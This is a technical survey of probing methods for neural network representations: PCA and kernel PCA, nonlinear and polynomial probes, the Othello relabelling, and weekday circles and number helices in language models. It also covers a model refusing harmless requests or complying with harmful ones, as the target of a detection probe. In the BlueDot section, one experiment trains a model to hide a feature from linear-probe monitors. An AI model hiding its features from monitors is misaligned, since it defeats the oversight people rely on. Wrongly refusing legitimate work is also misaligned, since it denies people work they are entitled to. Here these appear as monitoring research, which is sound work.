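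These areas are inflated because Cadieu and colleagues measured the error on the same images they used for fitting. Each added component fits some of the labels, even if the activations are unrelated to them. If the error is converted to an accuracy that is zero for a useless predictor, the curve for unrelated activations rises in a straight line to one and has an area of 0.5. The model of the early visual cortex has an area of 0.52 on the hardest pictures, only slightly above this baseline.

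The paper's most striking claim was that AlexNet outscored the IT cortex on the hardest pictures, 0.75 to 0.72. But the comparison used 4,096 noiseless units from AlexNet and 168 noisy recording sites from the cortex. When Cadieu and colleagues extrapolated to an unlimited number of sites, the IT score rose to 0.75, matching AlexNet's. They describe the measurements as close to saturation, which is reasonable for the IT cortex but less so for V4, whose score on the hardest pictures rose from 0.56 to 0.66 in the same extrapolation.

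Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) dealt with both problems in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*. They replaced the hard cut-off of kernel PCA with kernel ridge regression. They predicted each of the 1,960 hardest images from a model fitted to the others, so a score of zero now meant chance. They still used the same prediction errors to choose the bandwidth from 32 values around the median distance.

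To match the limits of the cortical recordings, they also took only 80 units from each network, the same as the number of recording sites, and added random noise to them. The variance of the noise grew with the size of the response, at a rate estimated from the recordings. They found that this noise lowered scores more than real recording noise did, so the comparison was, if anything, unfair to the networks.

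With these handicaps, the networks' best scores fell from above 0.5 to below 0.35, and AlexNet now did worse than the IT cortex. Only a newer network, built by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus in 2013, matched the cortex. Both networks did better than 40 single neurons, whose signals are noisier than those from sites that pick up several neurons at once. Such a ranking therefore depends heavily on how many units the analyst samples and how noisy they are. The same would apply to a comparison of two language models with layers of different widths.

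Cadieu and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a linear classifier, trained on 80% of the images and tested on the rest. The ranking was much the same, so they could have reached their main conclusion without the kernel. This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing the kernel with a linear readout, but we can't tell how much the kernel helped on any one set of activations, because they measured squared error for the kernel analysis and accuracy for the linear classifier.

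Although the scores matched, a linear model based on the units of Zeiler and Fergus's network left over 40% of the predictable variation in the IT responses unexplained.

### How many ordinary components a probe needs

Ordinary PCA cannot add curved boundaries, so these studies are evidence only about what the reduction loses. Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) measured this loss across a whole network in *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*. They used a ResNet-18, an image classifier with eight blocks of layers, that labels 92.5% of new CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. For each block, they standardised the activations, computed the principal components from the training images and trained three classifiers on the first d components, with d ranging from one to the full size of the layer. They measured all accuracies on test images.

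In the last four blocks, accuracy rose steeply within the first ten components and then stayed level with every classifier tested. Two or three components were enough to reach 90% of the best accuracy in each of these blocks except the fifth. That threshold is lenient, because for a network with 92.5% accuracy it is about 83%, which means more than twice as many errors. Even so, the result on new photographs supports what Montavon and colleagues could show only on photographs used to train their networks.

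In the first four blocks, the number of components needed depended on the classifier. A ten-nearest-neighbour classifier did best with about 100 components and got worse with more. A nearest-class-mean classifier stopped improving at about the same point, while a linear support vector machine kept improving until it had all the components. The low-variance components therefore contained information about the class, but only the support vector machine could use it.

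The class-average classifier is linear, because the points equally far from two class averages form a flat surface. Harley and colleagues nevertheless describe the support vector machine as the only linear method of the three. The two differ in how they weight components. The class-average classifier weights each component by the difference between the class averages along it, which cannot be large if the component varies little. A support vector machine can give such a component a large weight if it helps separate the classes.

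The four activations at (±1, ±0.1), with the nuisance in the first coordinate and the label in the second, show what this can do. Suppose that in the training sample the nuisance happens to average 0.05 for one label and −0.05 for the other. The class averages then differ by 0.1 in the nuisance and by 0.2 in the label coordinate, so the possible scores are

0.1·(±1) + 0.2·(±0.1) = ±0.1 ± 0.02

The nuisance always determines the sign, and the classifier gets 52.5% of this sample right. Removing the label coordinate does not change this accuracy. An analyst who compared the two results would conclude that the reduction was harmless, although it had removed the only coordinate that determines the label. The accuracy of a trained linear probe would have fallen from 100% to 52.5%.

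This weakness affects a recent study of language models. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes can tell rhetorical questions from questions that ask for information. They recorded the activations of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B on 4,997 questions from Twitter and 971 from Reddit, then reduced them to 64 ordinary principal components. They measured success by the chance that a probe scores a random rhetorical question above a random informational one, so guessing would give 50%. At the last token, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine reached about 85–90% on the Twitter data and 80–85% on the Reddit data. A probe that used the difference between the class averages reached about 80% in the deeper layers.

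Yao and colleagues checked the effect of the reduction by repeating the analysis on the full activations, and the scores changed by less than one percentage point. But they report this check only for the difference-of-averages probe, which is the least able of the three to use low-variance components. For the other two, they argue that later components should add little because the 64th explains well under 1% of the variance. This doesn't follow, because 4,000 later components that each explained 0.01% of the variance would together explain 40%. A component's share of the variance is also a poor guide to how well it predicts the label, as the early blocks of ResNet-18 show.

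Reducing the dimension still made sense because the Reddit training set has only 384 questions. A probe on thousands of units could fit any labelling of them, which a probe on 64 components and a constant can't do. The logistic probe might have done worse on the full activations because of overfitting, or better because of signal in the later components.

The reduction may also have affected another finding. Probes trained on one data set worked fairly well on the other, at 70–80%, but their weight vectors had cosine similarities of only about 0.2 to 0.4. Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have several directions for rhetorical questions. However, each data set had its own 64 components, and a probe has zero weight outside them. Confining two probes to different subspaces will lower their cosine similarity even if the model has a single direction that falls only partly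 within each. The two probes also ranked the questions differently, which supports the authors' view without relying on the cosines, but the restriction to 64 components could have affected the rankings too.

Other recent studies varied the number of components, with mixed results. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses 16 components for its probes. Between 4 and 64 components, the best accuracy for each property varied by at most five percentage points. This is good evidence that the choice of 16 did not matter much within that range, but the study did not compare these results with probes on the full activations. Each reported accuracy is also the highest across all layers, so it could hide a drop in accuracy at a particular layer.

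*H-Probes* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. It probes a language model's activations for the structure of a tree while the model finds paths between the tree's nodes. Ten components held about 90% of the variance in most layers, which is enough by the usual rule of thumb. Yet the correlation between the probes' predictions and the true structure rose substantially between 10 and 50 components. The study kept ten for its main experiments because removing a small subspace gives a sharper test of whether the model uses it. This is a sensible reason, but the main probe scores therefore understate how much of the tree a linear probe could recover.

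*Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a language model on two data sets in turn. A linear probe could then tell from the activations which data set an item came from, but items from the two sets overlapped entirely on the first two principal components. Together, those two components held less than 13% of the variance, and the first ten held less than 30%. Analysts often begin by plotting the leading components, and here that plot would have shown no sign that the model retained the order of its training.

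That result also bears on an argument in *AdaptiveK* (2025), which trained a linear probe to predict the complexity of a text. Because a probe with a weight for every unit might memorise its training data, the study repeated the test with 10 to 500 principal components, on the grounds that a few dimensions should be enough if complexity is linearly encoded. A linear property does need only one dimension, but PCA may not rank that dimension among the first 500. A high score with ten components would be good evidence against memorisation, but a low score could mean either that the full probe had memorised its data or that it had found a real direction with little variance.

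## Kernel and polynomial probes compared with linear ones

PCA and kernel PCA choose their coordinates without labels, so they can discard a property before anyone trains a probe. A supervised nonlinear probe avoids this problem by using the labels to fit the nonlinear part of the readout too. Such probes often score higher than linear ones, but in several well-known cases the gain did not come from the network storing the property nonlinearly.

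### What the labels can adjust

In both kernel PCA and kernel ridge regression, the labels determine the weights, but the similarity measure is fixed. Some probes also learn the similarity measure by replacing k(x, y) with k(Bx, By), where B is a matrix learned from the labels that determines how much each direction affects the similarity. A multilayer probe goes further and learns its own nonlinear features. The usual version has two layers and computes W₁·max(0, W₂h), with both matrices fitted to the labels.

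The four activations at (±1, ±0.1) show the advantage of learning B. RBF kernel PCA ranked the irrelevant first coordinate far above the second, which held the label. A learned B can multiply the first coordinate by zero and the second by ten, so that the kernel depends only on the coordinate that holds the label. But B may contain thousands of adjustable numbers, which can also fit chance patterns.

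### A structural probe for syntax

A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The old dog barked", "the" and "old" both attach to "dog", which attaches to "barked". The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "the" and "barked" are two links apart.

Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, from 2019, looks for these distances in a language model's activations. It learns a matrix B such that the ordinary distance between two transformed activations,

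r = ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖,

is close to the tree distance between words i and j. An algorithm then builds a tree by repeatedly adding the shortest link that connects a new word. The attachment score is the percentage of true links in this tree. A second measure is the rank correlation between predicted and true distances over all pairs of words.

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced r with a distance in a kernel's feature space. For any kernel, the squared distance between two points there is k(x, x) − 2k(x, y) + k(y, y). With the RBF kernel the probe's distance becomes

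d = √(2 − 2·exp(−r²/(2σ²)))

The probe still learns only the matrix B, so it has no more parameters than before. The method computes no components and compares only words within the same sentence, so it does not use kernel PCA.

White and colleagues tested the probes on the last layer of multilingual BERT, using up to 12,000 sentences in each of six languages.

| Language | Linear, attachments (%) | Polynomial | Sigmoid | RBF | Linear, correlation | RBF, correlation |
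|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.39 | 50.10 | 43.14 | 60.99 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| English | 57.96 | 59.67 | 41.62 | 62.77 | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Finnish | 59.90 | 57.12 | 53.14 | 63.08 | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| Korean | 68.63 | 67.58 | 44.48 | 71.87 | 0.703 | 0.692 |
| Tamil | 48.52 | 54.43 | 44.30 | 56.96 | 0.512 | 0.538 |
| Turkish | 58.87 | 55.29 | 51.77 | 61.67 | 0.678 | 0.684 |

The RBF probe found more correct attachments than the linear probe in all six languages, by 2.6 points in Basque and 8.4 in Tamil, and every gain was statistically significant. But its distance correlation was lower in English, Finnish and Korean. The polynomial kernel beat the linear probe only in English and Tamil, and the sigmoid kernel, which passes the inner product through an S-shaped function, did worse in every language. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge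 nonlinearly.

The RBF formula is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The distance d rises whenever r rises, so for any given B the RBF probe and the linear probe rank all pairs of words in the same order. The tree and the rank correlation depend only on this order. A linear probe with the B that the RBF probe learned for English would therefore give the same trees and the same 62.77%, apart from rounding. This means a linear probe could have recovered all the syntax that the RBF probe recovered, but its training didn't lead to the right matrix.

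The linear and RBF probes both minimise the average gap between predicted and true distances, but the kernel changes which distinctions matter most in training. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs of words but only 19 links, so much of the linear probe's training goes towards distinctions among unlinked pairs, such as whether two words are seven or eight steps apart. The RBF distance cannot exceed √2, or about 1.41. The RBF probe can match linked words exactly, at a distance of one, but for all other pairs it can only push the distance towards the limit. Its training is therefore close to the task of separating linked pairs from unlinked ones, which is what the attachment score measures.

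White and colleagues suggest that the bounded distance may partly explain why the RBF probe does better on attachments than on correlation. It doesn't explain why the correlation rose in Basque, Tamil and Turkish. Penalties that keep B small may also have contributed to the RBF probe's gains. Training a linear probe to match tree distances capped at 1.41 would show how much of the gain comes from the cap.

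Polynomial and sigmoid kernels can change the order of the distances, so a probe that uses them can produce trees that no linear probe could with the same B. The polynomial probe's correlations in English (0.764) and Tamil (0.578) were the highest of any probe in those languages, and they are the study's best evidence for a curved encoding. But a polynomial kernel with a large constant c gives nearly the same distances as a linear probe, up to scale, so the polynomial probe should be able to match the linear one. It scored 8 points lower in Basque, which suggests that training or the choice of settings affected these scores too.

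Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, could not reproduce the original work because they found it unclear how its probes compute distances. They designed simpler versions that apply a nonlinear function to each word separately and then measure ordinary distance. Their "RBF" function, exp(−‖Bh‖²/(2σ²)), depends on the length of a single transformed vector, so it is not a kernel that compares two words. As printed, it gives each word a single number, so all the words would lie on a line and every predicted tree would be an unbranched chain, unless the code applies the function to each coordinate separately.

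On English text, this probe scored 69.71% on the last layer of BERT, compared with 66.65% for a linear probe. On the larger BERT model, it scored 60.77% and the linear probe scored 60.10%. These results come from a different method, so they neither confirm nor refute the original finding.

### Attention as a kernel method

White and colleagues explain the RBF kernel's success by its resemblance to attention, the operation through which a transformer's words collect information from one another. Before normalisation, the weight that word j gives to word i is

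exp((Khᵢ)·(Qhⱼ)/√m)

where K and Q are learned matrices and m is the number of dimensions they map into. Suppose that K and Q are the same matrix B and that all the transformed vectors have length one. Then r² = 2 − 2(Bhᵢ)·(Bhⱼ), and the RBF kernel equals a constant times exp((Bhᵢ)·(Bhⱼ)/σ²). Setting σ² = √m makes the two expressions proportional.

Real attention rarely meets these conditions. A kernel must be symmetric, but K and Q are separate matrices, so "dog" can attend strongly to "barked" while "barked" barely attends to "dog". The probed activations also came from BERT's last layer, which has no attention layer after it. White and colleagues reply that each layer adds its output to its input, so the last layer should still resemble the earlier ones. This is plausible, but the attention argument is meant to explain an advantage of the RBF kernel that a linear probe with the same B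 would share.

*Unveiling the Hidden Structure of Self-Attention via Kernel Principal Component Analysis* (Teo and Nguyen, 2025) derives self-attention from kernel PCA. Each kernel PCA coordinate is a weighted sum of similarities to the training activations. Attention also sums similarities, one exponential similarity per word, each multiplied by a "value" vector computed from that word, and then divides by the sum of the similarities. If the values equaled suitably scaled kernel PCA weights, each attention output would be a kernel principal component of the words being attended to.

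The components in that correspondence describe the words of one text. An analyst's kernel PCA describes how activations vary across thousands of inputs, and its components need not match anything attention computes. The correspondence is therefore a poor reason to expect RBF kernel PCA to suit a transformer's activations.

### Which probes survive a change of coordinates

Choosing a kernel because it works doesn't explain why that kernel should be used rather than another. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) instead derives a family of probes from a requirement. The paper starts with two language models that give identical output scores for every input. Each model's last step uses a matrix to turn the final activations into scores. If that matrix has full rank, the scores determine the activations, so a fixed linear map converts one model's activations into the other's.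 The proof also assumes that the activations span the whole space, which makes the map invertible. If the readout includes constants, the activations can also differ by a shift.

An affine change of coordinates is an invertible linear map followed by a shift. It doesn't affect the model's behaviour if the readout changes to match. Lee and Kondor argue that a claim about what a representation contains shouldn't depend on which of these equivalent coordinate systems the model uses. A family of probes should therefore be closed under affine changes, so that if f(h) is in the family, f(Ah + b) is too. Linear probes with a constant meet this requirement, because a weighted sum of the entries of Ah + b is a weighted sum of the entries of h plus a constant.

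The second requirement is that the probe be shallow. Lee and Kondor define this to mean that every score the family can produce is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite list of continuous functions. They prove that, apart from the trivial family that contains only zero, the only families that meet both requirements are those made up of all polynomials up to some degree ℓ. Linear probes are the case ℓ = 1.

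For example, stretching and shifting the square of a single activation x gives (ax + b)², which is always a weighted sum of x², x and a constant, so these three functions cover every case. Stretching the exponential eˣ gives e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on, none of which is a weighted sum of the others, so no finite list is enough. With several units, the family must contain all polynomials up to its degree, because a change of coordinates can turn x₁² into (x₁ + x₂)², which introduces the product x₁x₂.

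A full quadratic probe on 4,096 units has 8,394,753 coefficients. Lee and Kondor therefore also use low-rank probes, which are built from a few products of linear scores. A rank-one probe has the form

(v₁·h + b₁)(v₂·h + b₂) + w·h + b

and needs only about 12,000 weights. Affine changes keep it in this form. A probe that uses a short list of selected products, such as x₃x₁₇, has no such stability. In a test on artificial data with 64 dimensions, a probe restricted to 50 products failed completely after a change of coordinates, while a full quadratic probe could be converted exactly.

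Their synthetic tests also confirm that each increase in degree lets probes separate labels that lower-degree probes cannot. One test places 2N points around a circle with alternating labels. A polynomial of degree N − 1 can change sign at most 2N − 2 times around a circle, but the labels change 2N times. For every N from 2 to 8, probes of degree N − 1 performed at chance, and those of degree N classified 98.5% to 99.5% of held-out points correctly.

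The main test on language models was about whether a verb agrees in number with a subject. If singular is −1 and plural is +1, the two words agree when the product of their values is +1, which is the XOR problem again. Lee and Kondor first trained 30 linear probes for various grammatical properties and applied them to both words. They then trained a second probe on the resulting 60 scores and measured the probability that this probe ranks an agreeing pair above a disagreeing one.

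| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-one quadratic | Gain of rank-one over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 73.3% | 81.9% | 90.1% | 16.8 points |
| Pythia-160m | 74.0% | 85.5% | 93.0% | 19.0 points |
| Pythia-410m | 75.5% | 87.2% | 95.5% | 20.0 points |

The full quadratic probe scored almost perfectly on its training data but worse than the rank-one probe on new data, so it overfitted. Probes on the full activations of the two words did worse still, 20 to 32 points below the rank-one probe. The nonlinear readout therefore also needed the labelled reduction to 60 scores, which could keep a grammatical property even if that property accounted for very little of the variance.

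The quadratic probe was bound to do better, because the label is by construction the product of two linearly readable properties. The subject and verb in each pair also came from different sentences, so the models never processed them together and could not have computed whether they agreed. The experiment shows that a quadratic probe can combine the two properties much better than a linear one can, but it isn't evidence that the models represent agreement in a curved form.

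Detecting the XOR of two properties can be useful in practice. Lee and Kondor wanted to flag cases where a model either complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, which is the XOR of "the request is harmful" and "the model refused". A linear probe on scores for the two properties ranked 90.6% of pairs correctly, while a rank-one quadratic probe ranked 97.6% correctly.

### What the theorem implies for kernel PCA

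Linear probes on the components of RBF kernel PCA form a finite-dimensional family, but their scores are sums of round bumps, not polynomials. By the theorem, some affine change of coordinates must therefore take a probe outside the family. Stretching one axis does this because it turns round bumps into oval ones. The family of all bumps of every shape and position is closed under affine changes, but it is infinite-dimensional and can fit almost anything.

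A polynomial kernel with a positive constant comes closer, because linear probes on its complete set of components are exactly the polynomial family in the theorem. For degree 2 and 4,096 units, however, a complete set requires at least 8,394,753 training activations. If the analyst keeps only the leading components, the probe family is a small part of the polynomial family and is no longer closed under affine changes.

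Even rescaling the activations can change whether a probe succeeds, as the XOR points show. With the kernel (x·y + 2)², the coordinates x₁ and x₂ come before their product in the kernel PCA components, so a probe on the first component alone fails. Doubling all the activations turns the kernel into (4x·y + 2)², which equals 16(x·y + ½)². The product then comes first, and a probe on that component gets every label right. If the readout weights were halved at the same time, the model would behave as before.

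The theorem assumes a fixed list of functions, but an analyst would recompute the components after a change of coordinates, so the theorem does not rule out every use of kernel PCA. Whitening the activations before and after any invertible affine change gives results that differ only by a rotation, which leaves every RBF kernel value the same. Whitening followed by RBF kernel PCA, which is not a polynomial method, therefore gives the same coordinates in both cases. Whitening needs many more activations than units and amplifies noise, so it can reduce accuracy.

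Lee and Kondor prove the affine symmetry only for the final layer. They point out that middle layers, where most probing takes place, may have different symmetries and so allow other kinds of probe.

### Black and white, mine and yours

The best-known case in which a nonlinear probe seemed necessary is the Othello network. In Othello, players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict legal moves from 20 million randomly generated games. The network received each game only as a list of moves, but its top prediction was illegal just 0.01% of the time.

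Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, only slightly better than the 27–29% error on a network with random weights. Two-layer probes reduced the error to 1.7%, but their error on the random network was still about 25%, so they were not just working out the board from the information about moves that any network retains. Li and colleagues also used the two-layer probes to edit the activations as if a disc had changed colour, and the network's predicted moves changed to match the new board. They concluded that the network had a nonlinear representation of the board.

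In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used linear probes on the same network but changed the labels to whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Probe and labels | Accuracy at the first of eight points in the network | Second | Fifth | Seventh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
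| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| Two-layer, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 88.6% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 94.8% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

With the new labels, the linear probe was more accurate at every point than the two-layer probe was with the old ones. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same contrast in a network they trained. Their linear probes reached about 75% accuracy at every layer with the labels "black" and "white", and between 90.8% and 99.5% with "mine" and "yours". They point out that the network must predict moves for both sides in turn. The rules for a legal move refer only to one's own discs and the opponent's, so these are the natural categories for the task.

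The two sets of labels differ by a multiplication. For an occupied square, let s be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is, and let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then

m = s·t and s = m·t

A black disc counts as "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's. If the network stores ownership and turn along separate directions, then predicting colour is the XOR problem, which a two-layer probe can solve but a linear probe can't. In Lee and Kondor's terms, ownership has degree 1 and colour has degree 2. If we used only positions where black is about to move, turn would be constant and the same linear probe would predict both ownership and colour.

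This also explains why the linear probes for colour stayed near 75% accuracy. Averaged over a game, about half the squares are empty, and a linear probe can recognise those. If it guesses the colour of every disc, it is right on the empty half and on half of the rest, or about 75% in total, so the linear probes did little better than guessing the colour of the discs.

Nanda and colleagues also edited the network's activations by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" at each layer. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Without an edit, the predictions contained 2.72 errors on average. Their edit reduced this to 0.10, and the earlier edit based on nonlinear probes reduced it to 0.12. Both edits therefore showed that the network uses information about the board, but the success of the nonlinear edit did not establish that this information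 had a nonlinear form.

Nanda and colleagues say their result adds to the earlier study rather than contradicting it. They compare the problem to finding a unit that stores the square of a distance. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, but the second is more natural if the network is computing gravity, which depends on squared distance. In Othello, the advantage of the later study's labels was that a simpler probe predicted them more accurately.

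Kernel PCA could have led to the same mistake as the two-layer probe. With a polynomial kernel of degree 2, its features include the product m·t for every square, so a linear probe on enough components could read the colour of each disc. The analyst might then have reported a nonlinear representation of colour without noticing the linear representation of ownership. Before concluding from a gain on XOR-like labels that a representation is nonlinear, an analyst can check whether combining the label with a second property gives one that a linear probe can read.

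### A feature hidden on purpose

Relabelling doesn't always remove the need for a nonlinear probe. In 2026 BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, released a small text classifier as a puzzle. It detects eight properties of a short text, including whether it mentions food or a country, with over 95% accuracy for each. In a middle layer with 64 units, linear probes recovered seven of the properties almost perfectly. The eighth was whether the text mentions a country. For that property, a linear probe ranked 48.7% of pairs correctly, no better than guessing, while a multilayer probe reached 98.7%.

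The classifier stores food and country along nearly the same direction. The activation along this direction is positive if the text mentions food and negative if it doesn't. It is close to zero if the text mentions a country and far from zero otherwise. A linear probe can read the sign but not the distance from zero. Squaring the position along the food direction was enough to rank 97.6% of pairs correctly for country. The Othello explanation does not work for country, because none of the 63 AND, OR or XOR combinations of two other properties matched the country label more than 51.2% of the time.

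Reducing the dimension first did little harm in this case. Logistic regression on the squares and products of the first eight ordinary principal components reached 97.3%. A quadratic probe reached 86% with two components and 99% with about twelve. This procedure is close to polynomial kernel PCA, except that it discards dimensions before the nonlinear step instead of after it.

The later layers receive only this layer's activations, and they still detect countries accurately. The classifier itself therefore uses the nonlinear feature, which is a stronger reason to attribute the feature to the network than probe accuracy is. But the puzzle's designers chose this arrangement, so it shows what a network can do, not how often ordinary training produces it. A further experiment trained a similar model to hide the country property from a linear probe. The linear score fell to 51.9% while a multilayer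 probe still scored 97.4%, so a monitor that uses only linear probes could miss a feature that training had hidden from them. Language models also have curved features that nobody deliberately put there, such as the circle of weekdays.

### When a stronger probe leaves the conclusion unchanged

Researchers often check linear probe results with a multilayer probe. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) studied how CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, represents spatial relations. They trained a linear probe to identify one of 16 relations from CLIP's summary of a caption, then changed one relation word, such as "on" to "beneath". The probe identified the new relation only 6.6 percentage points more often than chance. A probe on word counts beat chance by 35.9 points, so CLIP's summary had lost information present in the words.

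A probe with two hidden layers raised CLIP's figure from 6.6 to 8.6 points, still far below the figure for word counts. Garg and Shani therefore call a nonlinear explanation unlikely, but they don't rule it out, because the probes had only about 1,200 training captions and a multilayer probe may need more to find a complicated pattern. A linear probe identifying the relation at the relation word itself beat chance by 93 points, so where they probed mattered far more than the type of probe.

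In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) probed language models for the direction a person faces after a series of described turns. Multilayer probes were more accurate than linear ones on all the models they compared. With both kinds of probe, a model trained on images as well as text did better than a text-only model, and its accuracy rose until layer 20 and then declined. The linear probe was therefore good enough for comparing models and layers, but its accuracy would have been a misleading estimate of how much information about orientation the activations contain.

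Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026), in *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, used satellite images of tropical cyclones to test whether image models capture the air pressure at a storm's centre. Linear probes made much larger errors for intense storms than for moderate ones, and multilayer and transformer probes showed the same gap. A network trained from scratch on the task made smaller errors for intense storms, so the images contain more information about pressure than these probes recovered. The image models' activations for those storms lay closer together and varied along fewer directions. A more flexible probe can't restore differences that the image model has removed, though it might still find small differences that these probes missed.

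## Curved representations and other nonlinear embeddings

A linear probe could not recover the country property from BlueDot's classifier, but linear probes can recover properties from many curved representations, including activations that lie on a circle or a helix. Whether a probe succeeds depends on both the shape of the representation and the property being predicted.

### What a linear probe can read from a circle

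Suppose a network places the seven days of the week at equal steps around a circle, with day j at angle θ = 2πj/7, counting from Monday as day 0. Each activation is then (cos θ, sin θ). The points lie on a curve, but each coordinate is a linear readout of the activation. In a real layer, the circle would lie in a tilted plane within a space of thousands of dimensions, and two weight vectors could still recover both coordinates.

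A linear probe can also separate each day from the rest. For the day at angle φ, the score

cos φ·cos θ + sin φ·sin θ = cos(θ − φ)

equals 1 for that day, 0.62 for its two neighbours and less for the others, so a threshold of 0.81 works. The same method works for any number of points on a circle, but the gap shrinks. With 365 calendar dates, the neighbours score 0.99985, and a little noise would hide the difference.

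The day's number is harder to read. If Monday is 0 and Sunday is 6, the best linear fit is 3 − cos θ − 2.08·sin θ. It predicts 2.0, 0.8, 1.2, 3.0, 4.8, 5.2 and 4.0 for Monday to Sunday and explains only 66% of the variance. The fit is worst where the week wraps around, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but their numbers are the furthest apart. Two linear readouts, cos θ and sin θ, determine the day exactly, but an analyst who tried only to predict its number might conclude that the network represents the day imprecisely.

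A linear probe also can't pick out some groups of days, because a straight line cuts a circle into two arcs. It can separate the weekend from the other days but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. Of the 128 ways to label seven days with two classes, a line can produce 44, the number Cover's formula gives for seven points in a plane. A linear probe on kernel PCA components can produce the other 84, but it needs more than the first two components. With an RBF kernel, these are cos θ and sin θ again, up to scale and rotation. The next two pairs are the cosines and sines of 2θ and 3θ, and a linear probe on all six components can fit any labelling.

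### Circles in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the principal components of each reconstruction.

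They then scored each group on whether its pattern could be split into two simpler features that are either statistically independent or never active together. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days of the week, years of the twentieth century and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th as candidates for features that cannot be split. Each formed a circle in calendar order. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first measured how strongly the group responded, so keeping only the first component would have hidden the order of the days.

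There is some evidence that the models use these circles. Engels and colleagues asked questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, Llama 3 8B answered 29, and GPT-2 answered 8, which is about chance. A model can therefore have the circle without being able to do this arithmetic. In Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues replaced the day's position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

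It also usually worked better than replacing the first five principal components. That comparison isn't quite even, though, because replacing those components left the rest of the activation unchanged, and the rest could still encode the original day.

Engels and colleagues located the circle for these edits by reducing the activations to five ordinary principal components and training a linear probe to predict (cos θ, sin θ). Linear probes can therefore recover positions on the circle. Seven yes-or-no probes, one for each day, would also have identified the days, but their accuracies would not have shown the circular order.

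Researchers disagree about whether to call such a representation linear. Lee and colleagues list circles, spirals and concentric codes among the counterexamples to the strong linear representation hypothesis. Engels and colleagues regard their circles as linear in that each lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace, but nonlinear in that the subspace has more than one dimension. Having more than one dimension matters little for probing, because a linear probe can have several outputs.

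### Seven points or a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues also found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activations slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved them towards Tuesday. This suggested that the circle represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested that idea, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that the days behave more like seven separate states.

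Gupta and colleagues gave the model sentences that paired each day of the week with 22 clock times. The first principal component mostly tracked the time, and the next two contained the weekday circle. Changing the time moved activations around the circle by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. When the researchers pushed activations halfway towards a neighbouring day, the model's predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Pushes of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

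As a sentence became less definite about which of two days it referred to, its activation mostly moved towards the centre of the circle along one day's spoke, rather than around the circle towards the other day. Uncertainty between two days therefore did not fill the gaps either.

Gupta and colleagues also drew a smooth closed curve through the seven average activations and moved activations along it at an early layer. The model's output changed little near each day's average and quickly in between. This pattern fits separate states, but they caution that researchers don't yet fully understand why the stable regions form. The result may not extend to continuous concepts such as colour, because weekdays are discrete.

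The finding matters for any method that fits a curve to activations. A probe trained to predict (cos θ, sin θ) will return an angle for a point between Monday and Tuesday, and an embedding will give that point coordinates, even if the network never produces that activation.

Context can also blur the circle. In 16-token excerpts of web text ending in a weekday, activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 times the radius apart. Gupta and colleagues then put each of the seven days into every excerpt in turn and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The scatter fell to 0.23, because the preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together. Without this step, an analyst could mistake the shifts for activations between the days.

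### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers below 100. A frequency analysis of GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360 showed patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The first principal component for 0 to 99 rose almost in a straight line. They therefore modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted sum of nine functions:

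a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

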